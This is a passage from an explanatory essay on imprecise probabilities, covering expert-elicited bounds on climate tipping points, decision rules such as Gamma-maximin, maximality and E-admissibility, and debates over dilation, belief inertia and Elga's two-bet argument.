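The experts' probability ranges were first combined with equal weights. Each expert's weight was then allowed to vary from zero to twice the equal share, and the weights were chosen to make the combined range as wide as possible. Suppose three experts give lower bounds of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Equal weights produce a combined lower bound of 0.2. With variable weights, the expert who gave 0 can have a weight of 2/3 and the expert who gave 0.2 a weight of 1/3, which reduces the bound to about 0.07.

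The researchers next calculated a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes. Without any information about how the changes affect each other, that bound would be the largest of the five individual lower bounds. The researchers could get a tighter bound because they had also asked how much triggering one change would raise or lower the probability of another.

If one change can raise the probability of another by only a limited amount, the probability that both happen is limited too. Suppose two changes each have a probability of 0.2, and the first can at most double the probability of the second. The probability that both happen is then at most 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the probability that at least one happens is at least 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.32. Without the limit, the lower bound would be 0.2.

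The resulting lower bounds on triggering at least one of the five changes were:

| Warming relative to 2000 | Equal weights | Variable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The paper's headline results are the more cautious figures of at least 16% for medium warming and at least 56% for high warming. These are one-sided because the upper bound was about 100% in every case except low warming with equal weights, where it was 86%.

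A lower bound was enough to support the researchers' argument that these are not remote possibilities. They compared their results with an economic assessment that gave a catastrophic loss of a quarter of world output a probability of 1.2% for 2.5 °C of warming and 6.8% for 6 °C. They acknowledge that the comparison is only suggestive, because nobody knows how much economic damage the five changes would do.

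The bounds are also conditional on the amount of warming, so an overall probability requires a judgement about how likely that warming is. For example, if warming above 4 °C has a probability of at least 10%, the chance that it happens and triggers at least one of the changes is at least 5.6%.

The researchers also calculated ranges from combinations of individual experts' answers, and at least 96% of these ranges lay within the one from variable weights. But the bounds are averages of opinions, so a more cautious reader who wanted to allow for every expert's view would use the lowest bound that any expert gave. For medium warming this could easily be zero, since a third of all the lower probabilities were zero.

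The sample may also have been biased, because participation was voluntary and scientists who worry about tipping points may have been more likely to take part. Kriegler and colleagues reply that the answers varied too much to come from a like-minded group. That is only partly reassuring, because a group can disagree widely and still be more worried on average than other scientists. They have a better answer to the concern that asking about an event makes it seem more probable. Experts could express concern through a high upper probability and still give a lower probability of zero, and they did so often enough to suggest that they felt free to do it.

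### What made the bounds possible

EFSA and the climate researchers each had a defined event, some explanation of how it could happen, and experts whose names they could publish.

EFSA requires a question that an experiment or study could settle, at least in principle. The climate events have clear end states, but the moment when a change becomes inevitable may be hard to observe. The researchers thought this might have made the experts less sure of their answers.

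The two cases differ most in how much a model contributed. In EFSA's examples, a formula calculates exposure from concentrations, portions and body weights, so the experts only have to judge those inputs. The climate researchers had no such formula, and the models of the time gave no quantitative information about how likely the West Antarctic ice sheet was to disintegrate. Their bounds therefore depend much more on judgement, which they based on physical mechanisms, such as melting from one ice sheet raising the sea level and destabilising the other, and on observations of ice that was already flowing faster.

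EFSA's assessors record who the experts were and how they reasoned, but not who said what. Kriegler and colleagues likewise listed all 52 participants but made individual answers anonymous. Readers can check whether a panel was qualified or one-sided, but they can't trace a range to the person who gave it.

The climate experts could also decline to give a range, and did so in 21% of their responses. One declined for the Greenland ice sheet because its melting was too far in the future, and another for the West Antarctic ice sheet because the time it would take to disintegrate was too uncertain.

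## How should one choose when a probability is only bounded?

Suppose a warehouse owner can pay €1,000 for a barrier that would fully protect stock worth €50,000 from a flood this year. If the river floods with probability p, going without the barrier costs her 50,000p on average. The barrier is worth buying if p is above 1,000/50,000, or 2%, which is her decision threshold. In general, if a precaution costs c and prevents a share r of a possible loss L, it is worth taking when:

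p > c / (r × L)

A barrier that saved only half the stock would therefore have a threshold of 4%. The formula assumes that each euro matters equally to her and that her decision doesn't affect whether the river floods.

She only needs to know which side of 2% the probability is on. She should buy the barrier if a hydrologist tells her the probability is between 3% and 20%, and go without it if he says it is at most 1%. An upper bound alone can only justify going without the barrier, and a lower bound alone can only justify buying it.

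A range of 0.1% to 10% doesn't determine whether the barrier is worth its price, because going without it has an expected cost of between €50 and €5,000. The same range would be enough to decide if the barrier cost less than €50 or more than €5,000. Further research would help her decide if it could put the whole range on one side of 2%. Lowering the upper bound from 10% to 5% wouldn't do that. If she can't get such evidence in time, she needs a rule for choosing.

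### Rules that pick a winner

Under the best-known rule, Gamma-maximin, she finds each option's lowest expected value under any distribution in her credal set and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. ("Gamma" is a traditional name for the set.) Going without the barrier has an expected cost of €5,000 at worst, and buying it costs €1,000, so she buys it. Under the optimistic counterpart, Gamma-maximax, she compares the options' highest expected values instead. Going without has an expected cost of €50 at best, which is less than €1,000, so she goes without.

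A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives the worst case a weight of w and the best case a weight of 1 − w. The weighted cost of going without the barrier is then 5,000w + 50(1 − w) euros, which exceeds €1,000 when w is above about 0.19. An owner who weights the two cases equally therefore buys the barrier, as she would if she put the probability of a flood at 5.05%.

### Rules that can leave the choice open

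Three other rules only exclude options, and may leave her with several:

- **Interval dominance** excludes an option if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option.
- **Maximality** excludes an option if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
- **E-admissibility** excludes an option unless at least one distribution in the set makes it the best of all those available, or joint best.

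All three permit her to buy the barrier or go without it, because buying is better if the probability is 10% and going without is better if it is 0.1%.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, points out that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. Interval dominance can still permit an option that they exclude. In his example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One gamble pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, while another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The first has the higher expected value whenever the probability of heads is below 75%, which is true across the whole range, so maximality excludes the second. The first gamble's expected value ranges from 1.12 to 2.8, and the second's from 0.93 to 2.78. Because these ranges overlap, interval dominance permits both.

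It takes three options to separate maximality from E-admissibility. Suppose the probability of an event H is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a person may choose one of the following:

- Bet A pays €1 if H happens.
- Bet B pays €1 if H doesn't happen.
- Option C pays 40 cents for certain.

A and B each have an expected value between 30 and 70 cents, so Gamma-maximin chooses C. Maximality also permits C, because C is better than A if the probability of H is 0.3 and better than B if it is 0.7. But C is not E-admissible, because no distribution makes it the best of the three. If the probability of H is at least 0.5, A is worth at least 50 cents, and otherwise B is worth more than 50 cents.

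| Rule | The barrier | A, B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Buy | C |
| Gamma-maximax | Go without | A or B |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Buy | A or B |
| Interval dominance | Either | Any |
| Maximality | Either | Any |
| E-admissibility | Either | A or B |

Troffaes proves the general relations between the rules. Every Gamma-maximax choice is E-admissible, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. A Gamma-maximin choice is always maximal but, like C, may not be E-admissible.

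### Should the worst case decide?

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave Gamma-maximin its standard defence in 1989. The rule secures the highest guaranteed expected utility, which is what someone would want if an opponent could pick the distribution after seeing her choice. It also recommends the two popular bets on Ellsberg's urn, because each has a better worst case than its alternative.

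Mogensen (2019) replies in *Maximal cluelessness* that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. The rule would choose C over A and B even if C paid only 31 cents. The rule is most extreme when someone knows least. If the warehouse owner's range for a flood were 0 to 1, it would tell her to pay €49,000 to protect stock worth €50,000. Mogensen also cites a proof by Brian Weatherson that someone who follows the rule may prefer one option to another whatever a piece of evidence turns out to be, yet not prefer it before learning the evidence.

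The Hurwicz rule avoids extreme pessimism, but the evidence does not determine the weight. Two owners with the same information and weights of 0.1 and 0.3 would make opposite decisions about the barrier. A weight is also not always equivalent to a precise probability. With a weight of 0.75 on the worst case, A and B are each worth 40 cents, as if H and its negation both had a probability of 0.4.

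### An experiment with worst-case agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed reinforcement learning agents to maximise a lower expectation. Such agents repeatedly choose an action, receive a reward and use the result to choose better. The agents in this paper use infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research that extends credal sets by attaching an extra term to each distribution. This term helps keep an agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

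In an experiment by Aryal and colleagues, agents chose between two arms of a slot machine. Arm 1 paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could reset both probabilities every round, so past rewards did not help predict future ones. The worst-case agent always chose arm 2 because its minimum probability was higher. This agent's worst possible result was better than that of the Bayesian agents in the comparison, but each of those agents was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

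Another experiment gives a better idea of the rule's costs. One arm paid 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "safe" worlds that was all. In "risky" worlds the better-paying arm also contained a trap that occasionally cost 1,000. The worst-case agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more but had no probability for whether the world was risky. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best strategy for someone who knows everything about the world:

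| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Worst-case | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

(The Bayesian agents here always chose the arm with the higher expected value. A version that explored more did about as badly with the mistaken prior.)

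In mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent's regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The arms differ by 0.4 per round in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 equals choosing the worse arm 99 times.

In mostly risky worlds, the worst-case agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly mistaken prior. But a Bayesian agent with a less mistaken prior might also have done well. The reported regrets are consistent with a trap that is triggered on about 1% of pulls. If that is right, the higher-reward arm is worth avoiding once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%, so a Bayesian agent that started with a probability of 10% would also have had reason to avoid it. The problems were also very simple, with few possible outcomes and no actions that affected later rounds.

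### Maximality or E-admissibility?

Walley favoured maximality, which follows from his interpretation of probabilities as prices. On his account, a person prefers A to C if she would pay something to swap C for A, and she would pay only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in her set. Mogensen quotes the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who praise the rule because it doesn't "contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none".

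Levi defended E-admissibility. One argument for it is that randomising can beat an option like C. If the person tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, her expected value is 50 cents whatever the probability of H, which is 10 cents more than C offers. So C is not maximal if she may randomise. Troffaes gives a similar case and suggests that perhaps we should not call such an option optimal. No randomised plan can beat an E-admissible option in this way, and if every randomised plan is available, maximality and E-admissibility select the same options.

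The argument is less persuasive once the coin has landed. She then holds either A or B, and neither is better than C under every distribution. Under maximality, she may swap her bet for C, even though she preferred the coin toss to C a moment earlier.

Mogensen objects that E-admissibility makes the choice between two options depend on a third. If only A and C are available, both are permissible, and the same is true of B and C. But C is not permissible when all three are available. This dependence seems reasonable here. Someone offered only A and C might take C because H could have a probability of only 0.3. If B is also available, that same possibility is a reason to take B instead.

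He also argues that E-admissibility conflicts with the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, since no single distribution favours both of them. This doesn't seem to distinguish E-admissibility from maximality, because each of Ellsberg's choices is between two bets, where the two rules agree. Both rules permit the common choices without recommending them.

The right choice depends partly on what the range means. On the "black box" reading, the person has a hidden probability for H. Whatever it is, A or B is better than C, so choosing C is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Steele with the general point that, on this reading, a rational choice must be best under some distribution in the set. Maximality is easier to defend if the person's belief is indeterminate, because then there is no hidden probability to make C a mistake.

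Computing time can matter when there are many options. With ten options, interval dominance requires 20 expectations, a lower and an upper one for each option, while maximality requires 90 lower expectations, one for each ordered pair. One method for E-admissibility requires ten linear programmes, though each is larger. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter, since it never excludes an option that the stricter rules would keep.

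### Does maximality permit too much?

Maximality excludes very few options when probability ranges are wide. If the owner's range for a flood were 0 to 1, maximality would allow her either to refuse the barrier at €1 or to buy it at €49,000.

Mogensen argues that much of charitable giving is in this position. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a young child's life for about $4,500 by distributing bed nets. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. If only these direct effects mattered, a donor who wanted to do the most good should pay for nets.

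But saving children's lives also affects the size of the population. Studies disagree about how much parents reduce the number of children they have in response, and a larger population could strain the environment or produce more inventions. Any of these effects might slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, if every future life counts. At that rate, raising the risk by one in 10¹⁶ would cancel out the benefit of saving one child.

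Nobody can rule out such a small change in either direction. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable credal set will include some distributions under which the nets do more good and others under which granting the wish does, so maximality permits either donation. He expects similar results for many other causes and doubts that direct efforts to reduce extinction risk would escape the problem. He knows of no rule that is better overall than maximality, but he doesn't insist that it is correct. He is still inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right.

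One can resist the conclusion by denying that the credal set must be so wide. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Dale Dorsey have argued that the unforeseeable effects of two actions probably cancel out, in which case the choice would depend on the direct effects. Mogensen sides with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who rejects this argument, but he admits that he can't prove how wide the set must be. The natural rule, that a range should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, fails for a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner with the opposite bias. The coin's chance of heads could be almost anything, but the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. Since no other rule is accepted, Mogensen relies on the intuition that our evidence about the far future is extremely poor.

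E-admissibility might rule out the wish once the donor considers other charities. Suppose the wish is better than the nets under some distribution because, on that distribution, nets cause harmful population growth. A family planning charity would then probably do more good than either. If some other charity is similarly better than the wish under every distribution where the wish is better than the nets, the wish is never the best option. Mogensen discusses this reply but doubts that suitable charities exist, because a family planning programme could also fail or have harmful side effects.

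Elliott Thornley developed a related argument in an essay that won an Effective Altruism Forum competition in August 2026. Thornley uses randomised plans to exclude actions that are not best under any distribution, and recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one. A judge called the argument "really neat" but gave the recommendation little weight, because an action can be best under one distribution and terrible under another (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*). E-admissibility has the same limitation in the warehouse example, where it permits both options.

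**Degrees of preference.** Another complaint is that maximality uses only the ends of a range. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule*, also a competition entry, describes someone who puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65. Maximality permits her to support a pause, oppose it or do neither, as it might if she thought the odds were exactly even.

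Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score. One version takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For the barrier, going without costs between €50 and €5,000, so the midpoint is €2,525 and the half-width is €2,475. The barrier's cost is fixed at €1,000:

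(2,525 − 1,000) / 2,475 ≈ 0.62 in favour of buying

A score above 1 would mean the ranges don't overlap. If the upper bound on the probability of a flood fell to 2.1%, the score would be 0.9 in favour of going without, but maximality would still permit either choice.

The score relies on the midpoint of each range, although "at most 10%" has the same midpoint as an estimate of 5%. Like interval dominance, it also ignores uncertainty that two options share. Bet A always leaves the bettor 10 cents better off than the same bet with a 10-cent entry fee, but scores only 0.25 against it. One judge suggested using the midpoint of the difference between the options, which would fix this case, but noted that such a rule can rank options in a circle. The judge also doubted that anyone could determine the ends of these ranges accurately enough to calculate a score.

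Some defenders of imprecise probabilities don't consider permissiveness a fault. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, argues that under severe uncertainty, rationality may only be able to rule out some options, and that optimising with possibly faulty probabilities doesn't guarantee success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise calls incomparable options a feature of the theory. Incomparable options differ from equally good ones because a small improvement to one need not settle the choice. A €10 discount on the barrier would settle it for an owner who considered buying and not buying equally good, but not for an owner whose probability range for a flood is 0.1% to 10%.

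The owner could decide on other grounds, such as a promise to look after customers' goods, but the donor in Mogensen's argument has none, because she cares only about doing the most good.

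## Do imprecise probabilities lead to bad learning or bad sequences of choices?

Under maximality or E-admissibility, a person with a wide range of probabilities may turn down a bet if its expected value is negative for some probability in that range. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that this discredits imprecise probabilities altogether, because the person may refuse two such bets in a row even when taking both would guarantee a profit.

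### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga offers two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The person decides about A and then immediately about B. She knows from the start that both are coming, learns nothing about the weather in between, and cares only about money. Accepting both bets earns her $5 whether or not it rains. She can be rational without accepting both, since someone nearly sure of rain expects to earn more from B alone. But Elga's main premise is that she would be irrational to refuse both.

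As with Levi's pair of bets on the die, a person with a precise probability can't reasonably refuse both bets, because A is worth taking if her probability of rain is below 0.6 and B is worth taking if it is above 0.4.

Now suppose her probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and B between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility permit her to refuse each one. She can justify refusing A because the probability of rain might be above 0.6, and refusing B because it might be below 0.4, but no single distribution justifies both refusals.

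Elga says he has no further argument for his premise. He asks readers to imagine someone who refuses both bets and to agree that she has made a mistake. She has clearly made one on Levi's "black box" reading, so the dispute is about people whose beliefs are indeterminate.

### Ways to avoid the double refusal

One option is to require her to bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, here 45%, so she would pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Elga replies that evidence too thin to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too thin to support a price of exactly $45.

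Her range could instead narrow when she acts, but then her opinion about the weather would change without any new evidence. Refusing A would eliminate every distribution that favoured A, leaving a range of 0.6 to 0.8, and she would then accept B. By the same reasoning, a person who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

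She could also evaluate whole plans. Before the first bet there are four: accept both, accept only A, accept only B, or refuse both. Accepting both is worth $5 under every distribution and refusing both is worth nothing, so all the usual rules exclude refusing both. However, Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that nobody offers her a choice between whole plans. By the time she decides about B, she has already accepted or refused A. This reply therefore works only if she must stick to a plan she made earlier, or if a sequence of actions can be irrational even when each action in it is rational.

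Elga objects to both versions of the reply with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused A and is now considering B. In the other, she was only ever offered B. Her beliefs and the possible payoffs from B are the same in both situations. Yet on both versions, refusing B is compatible with perfect rationality only if she was never offered A. Some philosophers accept this result, because people who keep to their plans sometimes do better than people who don't. They must then also accept that what she may rationally do now depends on something other than the consequences she can still affect.

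Chandler's own reply doesn't require the agent to commit to a plan. Suppose the agent follows Gamma-maximin, which judges each option by its lowest expected value, and works backwards from the second bet. If she had accepted A, adding B would guarantee her $5, whereas the expected value of A alone could be as low as −$5, so she would accept B. If she had refused A, the expected value of B could be as low as −$7.50, so she would refuse it. Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts both bets.

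Chandler proves that this works whatever her range for H, provided she knows that she will choose rationally, remember her first choice and keep the same beliefs about H. Even under these conditions, maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance permit her to refuse both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not rule out Gamma-maximin. He adds that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, a problem that arises from dilation.

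The last reply is to deny that refusing both bets is always irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that permit refusing both bets but do not require it. Such rules also permit her to accept both, so they never force her to give up the $5. Bradley and Steele add that an argument like Elga's would also show that no two goods are incomparable, which seems too strong. Still, this reply requires accepting that a person who wants only money, and knows that both bets will be offered, can pass up $5 without making a mistake.

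If Elga is right, Mogensen's argument about charities fails, because it needs a wide credal set. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, recommends the paper and dismisses a related argument on these grounds. But even a successful objection to every decision rule might not show that the beliefs themselves are faulty, since someone can be right to suspend judgement and still find it hard to act well.

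### Dilation

Evidence can also turn a precise probability into a wide range, an effect called dilation. Chandler credits the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman with the first detailed mathematical study of it, in 1993. The philosopher Roger White later presented it as a puzzle about a coin.

Suppose X is a sentence in a language that a woman cannot read, so her probability that X is true ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether X is true writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin. He writes the other on the tails side and paints over the original markings. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. She can now infer that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true.

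Take any distribution in her credal set and let x be its probability that X is true. The toss is independent of X, so:

P(heads and "X" up) = P(heads and X is true) = x/2
P(tails and "X" up) = P(tails and X is false) = (1 − x)/2
P("X" up) = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2
P(heads given "X" up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, her probability of heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to the whole range. If the coin had landed with "not X" up, her probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which also covers the whole range. So she could have predicted before the toss that she would lose her precise probability whichever side she saw.

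White finds this absurd, since a sentence the observer can't read seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. But the sentence is irrelevant only if the probability of X is exactly 1/2. Someone who was 90% confident in X would become 90% confident of heads on seeing the sentence, and defenders of precise probabilities would accept that. Someone who knows nothing about X hasn't ruled out that the sentence is strong evidence for or against heads.

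White also argues that dilation violates the reflection principle, which requires a person's current beliefs to match what she expects to believe later. The principle implies that if she knows her range for heads will soon be 0 to 1, it should be 0 to 1 already. But each distribution in the set obeys the principle, because its probability of heads will become x or 1 − x with equal probability, and these average to its current value, 1/2.

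The violation appears only in the interval for heads alone. The philosopher James Joyce and others reply that this interval omits part of her belief state. After she sees "X", every distribution in her set gives heads the same probability as X. After she sees "not X", every distribution gives heads the same probability as not-X. The two credal sets therefore differ, even though they give the same interval for heads. If a translator then told her that X was true, she would become certain of heads in the first case and certain of tails in the second.

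Her beliefs weren't fully precise before the toss either, because her probability that the coin would land heads with "X" up already ranged from 0 to 1/2. Joyce's reply removes the appearance of inconsistency, but dilation still affects how she bets. Before the toss, she would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if the coin lands heads. After seeing either side, she is no longer committed to paying anything for it.

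### Turning down free evidence

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that a person with precise probabilities never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she decides. Evidence is free if getting it costs nothing and leaves her options and their payoffs unchanged. Hearing how a novel ends isn't free for someone deciding whether to read it, because knowing the ending can make the book less enjoyable. Looking at free evidence lets her choose the best action for each possible finding, instead of one action for all of them. Averaged over the possible findings, her expected payoff is therefore at least as high as it would be with any single action.

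*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) uses two urns to illustrate how free evidence can improve a decision. One urn holds ten black marbles and the other ten white, and a fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bettor is offered a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If she doesn't know which urn was selected, the bet is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If she finds out before deciding, she can decline the bet when the urn is the white one, which raises her average winnings to ½ × 3 = 1.5.

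Now suppose she knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black. The probability of black is still exactly 1/2, and the bet is still worth 1. Once she learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. Under Gamma-maximin she would then refuse it and get 0. If she didn't learn the urn, she would take a bet worth 1, so she would pay any fee below 1 not to find out.

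This is consistent with Good's theorem, which implies only that each distribution in her credal set favours learning if it alone will guide the later choice. When the whole set will guide that choice, a distribution may favour not learning. Bradley and Steele illustrate this with a committee that includes Mrs Black, who is sure that the first urn holds all the black marbles, and Mr White, who is sure that the second does. Each would want the information if he or she could then decide alone. But under Gamma-maximin, the committee will refuse the bet whichever urn it learns about. Both members know this, so they would rather bet without the information.

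Under maximality the committee could do either after learning, so its members can't predict the result. Bradley and Steele deal with this by giving each member a set of possible values for learning. For Mrs Black, these are:

- 1.5 if the committee bets only on the first urn
- 1 if it bets on either urn
- 0 if it never bets
- −0.5 if it bets only on the second urn

Staying ignorant for a fee of 0.1 is worth 0.9. One option counts as worse for a member only if all its possible values are lower, so Mrs Black doesn't rule out either option. Maximality then permits the committee either to learn or to pay to stay ignorant.

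Maximality never requires anyone to avoid free evidence. For each probability function in the set, the possible later choices include those that maximize expected utility under that function. Good's theorem guarantees that, with those choices, learning is at least as good as ignorance under the same function. The same holds for E-admissibility.

| Rule | Refusing both of Elga's bets | Paying to avoid free evidence |
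|---|---|---|
| Expected value with precise probabilities | Never permitted | Never permitted |
| Gamma-maximin, with foresight | Never permitted | Sometimes required |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Sometimes permitted | Sometimes permitted, never required |

Bradley and Steele believe that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better than maximality here. Gamma-maximin ranks every pair of options, but the ranking of two options can reverse when each is combined with the same chance of a third. They use Seidenfeld's argument to show that anyone whose rankings reverse in this way will sometimes pay to avoid information. Maximality avoids the reversals by leaving some pairs unranked.

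They conclude that paying to avoid free evidence should never be the only permissible choice, which is a weaker standard than forbidding it. A critic could fairly reply that forbidding it is the more natural standard, and that if imprecise probabilities conflict with that standard, this is a reason to give them up. But the problem seems limited, since the known cases apparently all involve dilation.

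### Ranges that never narrow

If a person starts with a vacuous range for a hypothesis, ordinary evidence may never narrow it. This problem is called belief inertia.

Suppose a coin is either double-headed or fair, and a person's probability that it is double-headed ranges from 0 to 1. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. A double-headed coin always does this and a fair coin does it with probability 1/1,024, so the odds on "double-headed" rise by a factor of 1,024 under each prior in the set. A prior of 1/2 becomes 0.999, but a prior of 1/1,025 becomes 1/2, and a prior of one in a million becomes only about 0.001. Every posterior between 0 and 1 comes from some prior in the set, so the range is still 0 to 1.

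Removing the priors of exactly 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the remaining priors still produce every posterior between 0 and 1. Seeing more heads doesn't help either, because the set always contains a prior small enough to offset them. She can learn only from evidence that one hypothesis rules out entirely. A single tail would show that the coin isn't double-headed, provided she discards the distribution that gave tails zero probability.

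Inertia threatens one of the main arguments for using ranges, which is that they distinguish an untested coin from one that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. Suppose someone's credal set for the untested coin includes every possible distribution over its bias. For each chance of heads between 0 and 1, the set then includes a distribution that puts all its probability on that chance. Evidence from tosses never changes these distributions, so she could toss the coin 1,000 times without narrowing her range for the next toss.

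Walley accepted that vacuous priors produce vacuous posteriors and thought such models too trivial to be much use in practice. He proposed starting with a nearly vacuous range instead. The imprecise beta model does this for the untested coin by excluding distributions that are too certain about the bias. With s = 2, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses narrow the probability of heads on the next toss to between 0.499 and 0.501. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further than Walley, arguing that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief.

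The other remedy changes the updating rule so that it also discards priors that predicted the evidence very badly. One version keeps only the priors that gave the evidence at least a certain fraction of the highest probability any prior gave it. In the example, that highest probability is 1, from the prior that was certain the coin was double-headed.

Both repairs need a cut-off, and the answer depends heavily on it:

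| Repair | Cut-off | Probability of "double-headed" after ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly vacuous prior | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.91 to almost 1 |
| Nearly vacuous prior | 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.51 to almost 1 |
| Nearly vacuous prior | One in a million to one minus that | 0.001 to almost 1 |
| Discard bad predictors | Below 5% of the best | 0.98 to 1 |
| Discard bad predictors | Below 1% of the best | 0.90 to 1 |
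| Discard bad predictors | Below 0.1% of the best | 0.02 to 1 |

Critics call these cut-offs arbitrary, and her ignorance about the coin doesn't determine them. The philosophers Clinton Castro and Casey Hart use inertia to argue against the view that the evidence alone fixes which distributions belong in the set. The second repair has a further risk if she discards distributions permanently, because a misleading early run could eliminate some that the full record would have supported.

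Defenders can answer that a precise prior of 1/2 is no less arbitrary, and that the choice matters less as evidence accumulates. After 30 heads, the lower bound is above 0.999 in all six rows. After ten heads, though, she can conclude either that the coin is "almost certainly double-headed" or almost nothing, depending on the cut-off. People most want to use ranges when evidence is scarce, which is also when the choice matters most.

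### Are the endpoints falsely precise?

Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many people would hesitate to give a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and might prefer a range such as 10% to 80%. But if the evidence is too weak to support a figure of 54%, it also seems too weak to support exact limits of 10% and 80%.

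Carr (2019) argues that imprecise probabilities face the same charge of arbitrariness that was meant to motivate replacing precise ones. She proposes instead that a person has precise probabilities but is also uncertain about what her evidence supports. The philosopher Jon Williamson would stop at a single number, because he sees the start of a regress in which doubts about a number lead to a set of numbers, and doubts about the set lead to a set of sets.

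The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, just as someone calculating the path of a cannonball can ignore the moon but someone predicting tides can't. Sets of distributions can represent suspended judgement, which a single distribution can't, and a further layer would add difficulty for little benefit. This is a good reason to use sets as a tool, but it is less convincing as a claim about what people really believe, as the encyclopedia acknowledges.

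Another answer is that the endpoints are vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain. In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) treats imprecise belief as a case of vagueness and argues that this treatment also defeats Elga's argument about the two bets. Vague endpoints fit the toothpaste example well, but the calculations for natural extension and p-boxes need definite numbers.

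Walley's theory allows a reply that suits published bounds better. He thought that most models describe only some of a person's commitments, so a stated bound need not be the tightest one the person would accept. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam's probability of failure is at most about 4% or 5%. She can say "at most 6%" without deciding exactly where her limit is, because raising an upper bound makes it weaker but not false. If she instead held a precise probability of 4.7%, rounding it to 6% would misstate it.

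Williamson objects that such prices reveal too little about belief, since an overly cautious person could refuse all but extremely favourable bets. Rounding outwards has the same drawback. If the engineer said "at most 50%", she would be even less likely to be wrong, but her answer would help few people make a decision. Even modest rounding can matter near a decision threshold. If repairs are worth their cost only when the probability is above 5%, "at most 6%" leaves the decision open, and she would have to work out whether her evidence supports a limit below 5%.

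## Can forecasts given as bounds be scored?

A forecaster can lower her risk of being wrong by stating wider bounds than she believes. Forecasting tournaments deal with a similar problem for precise probabilities by using scores that reward honesty. Probability ranges are harder to score because nobody observes a probability. We can check a range for tomorrow's temperature against the actual temperature, but seeing whether it rains doesn't tell us whether the chance of rain was between 20% and 60%.

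### Scoring a precise forecast

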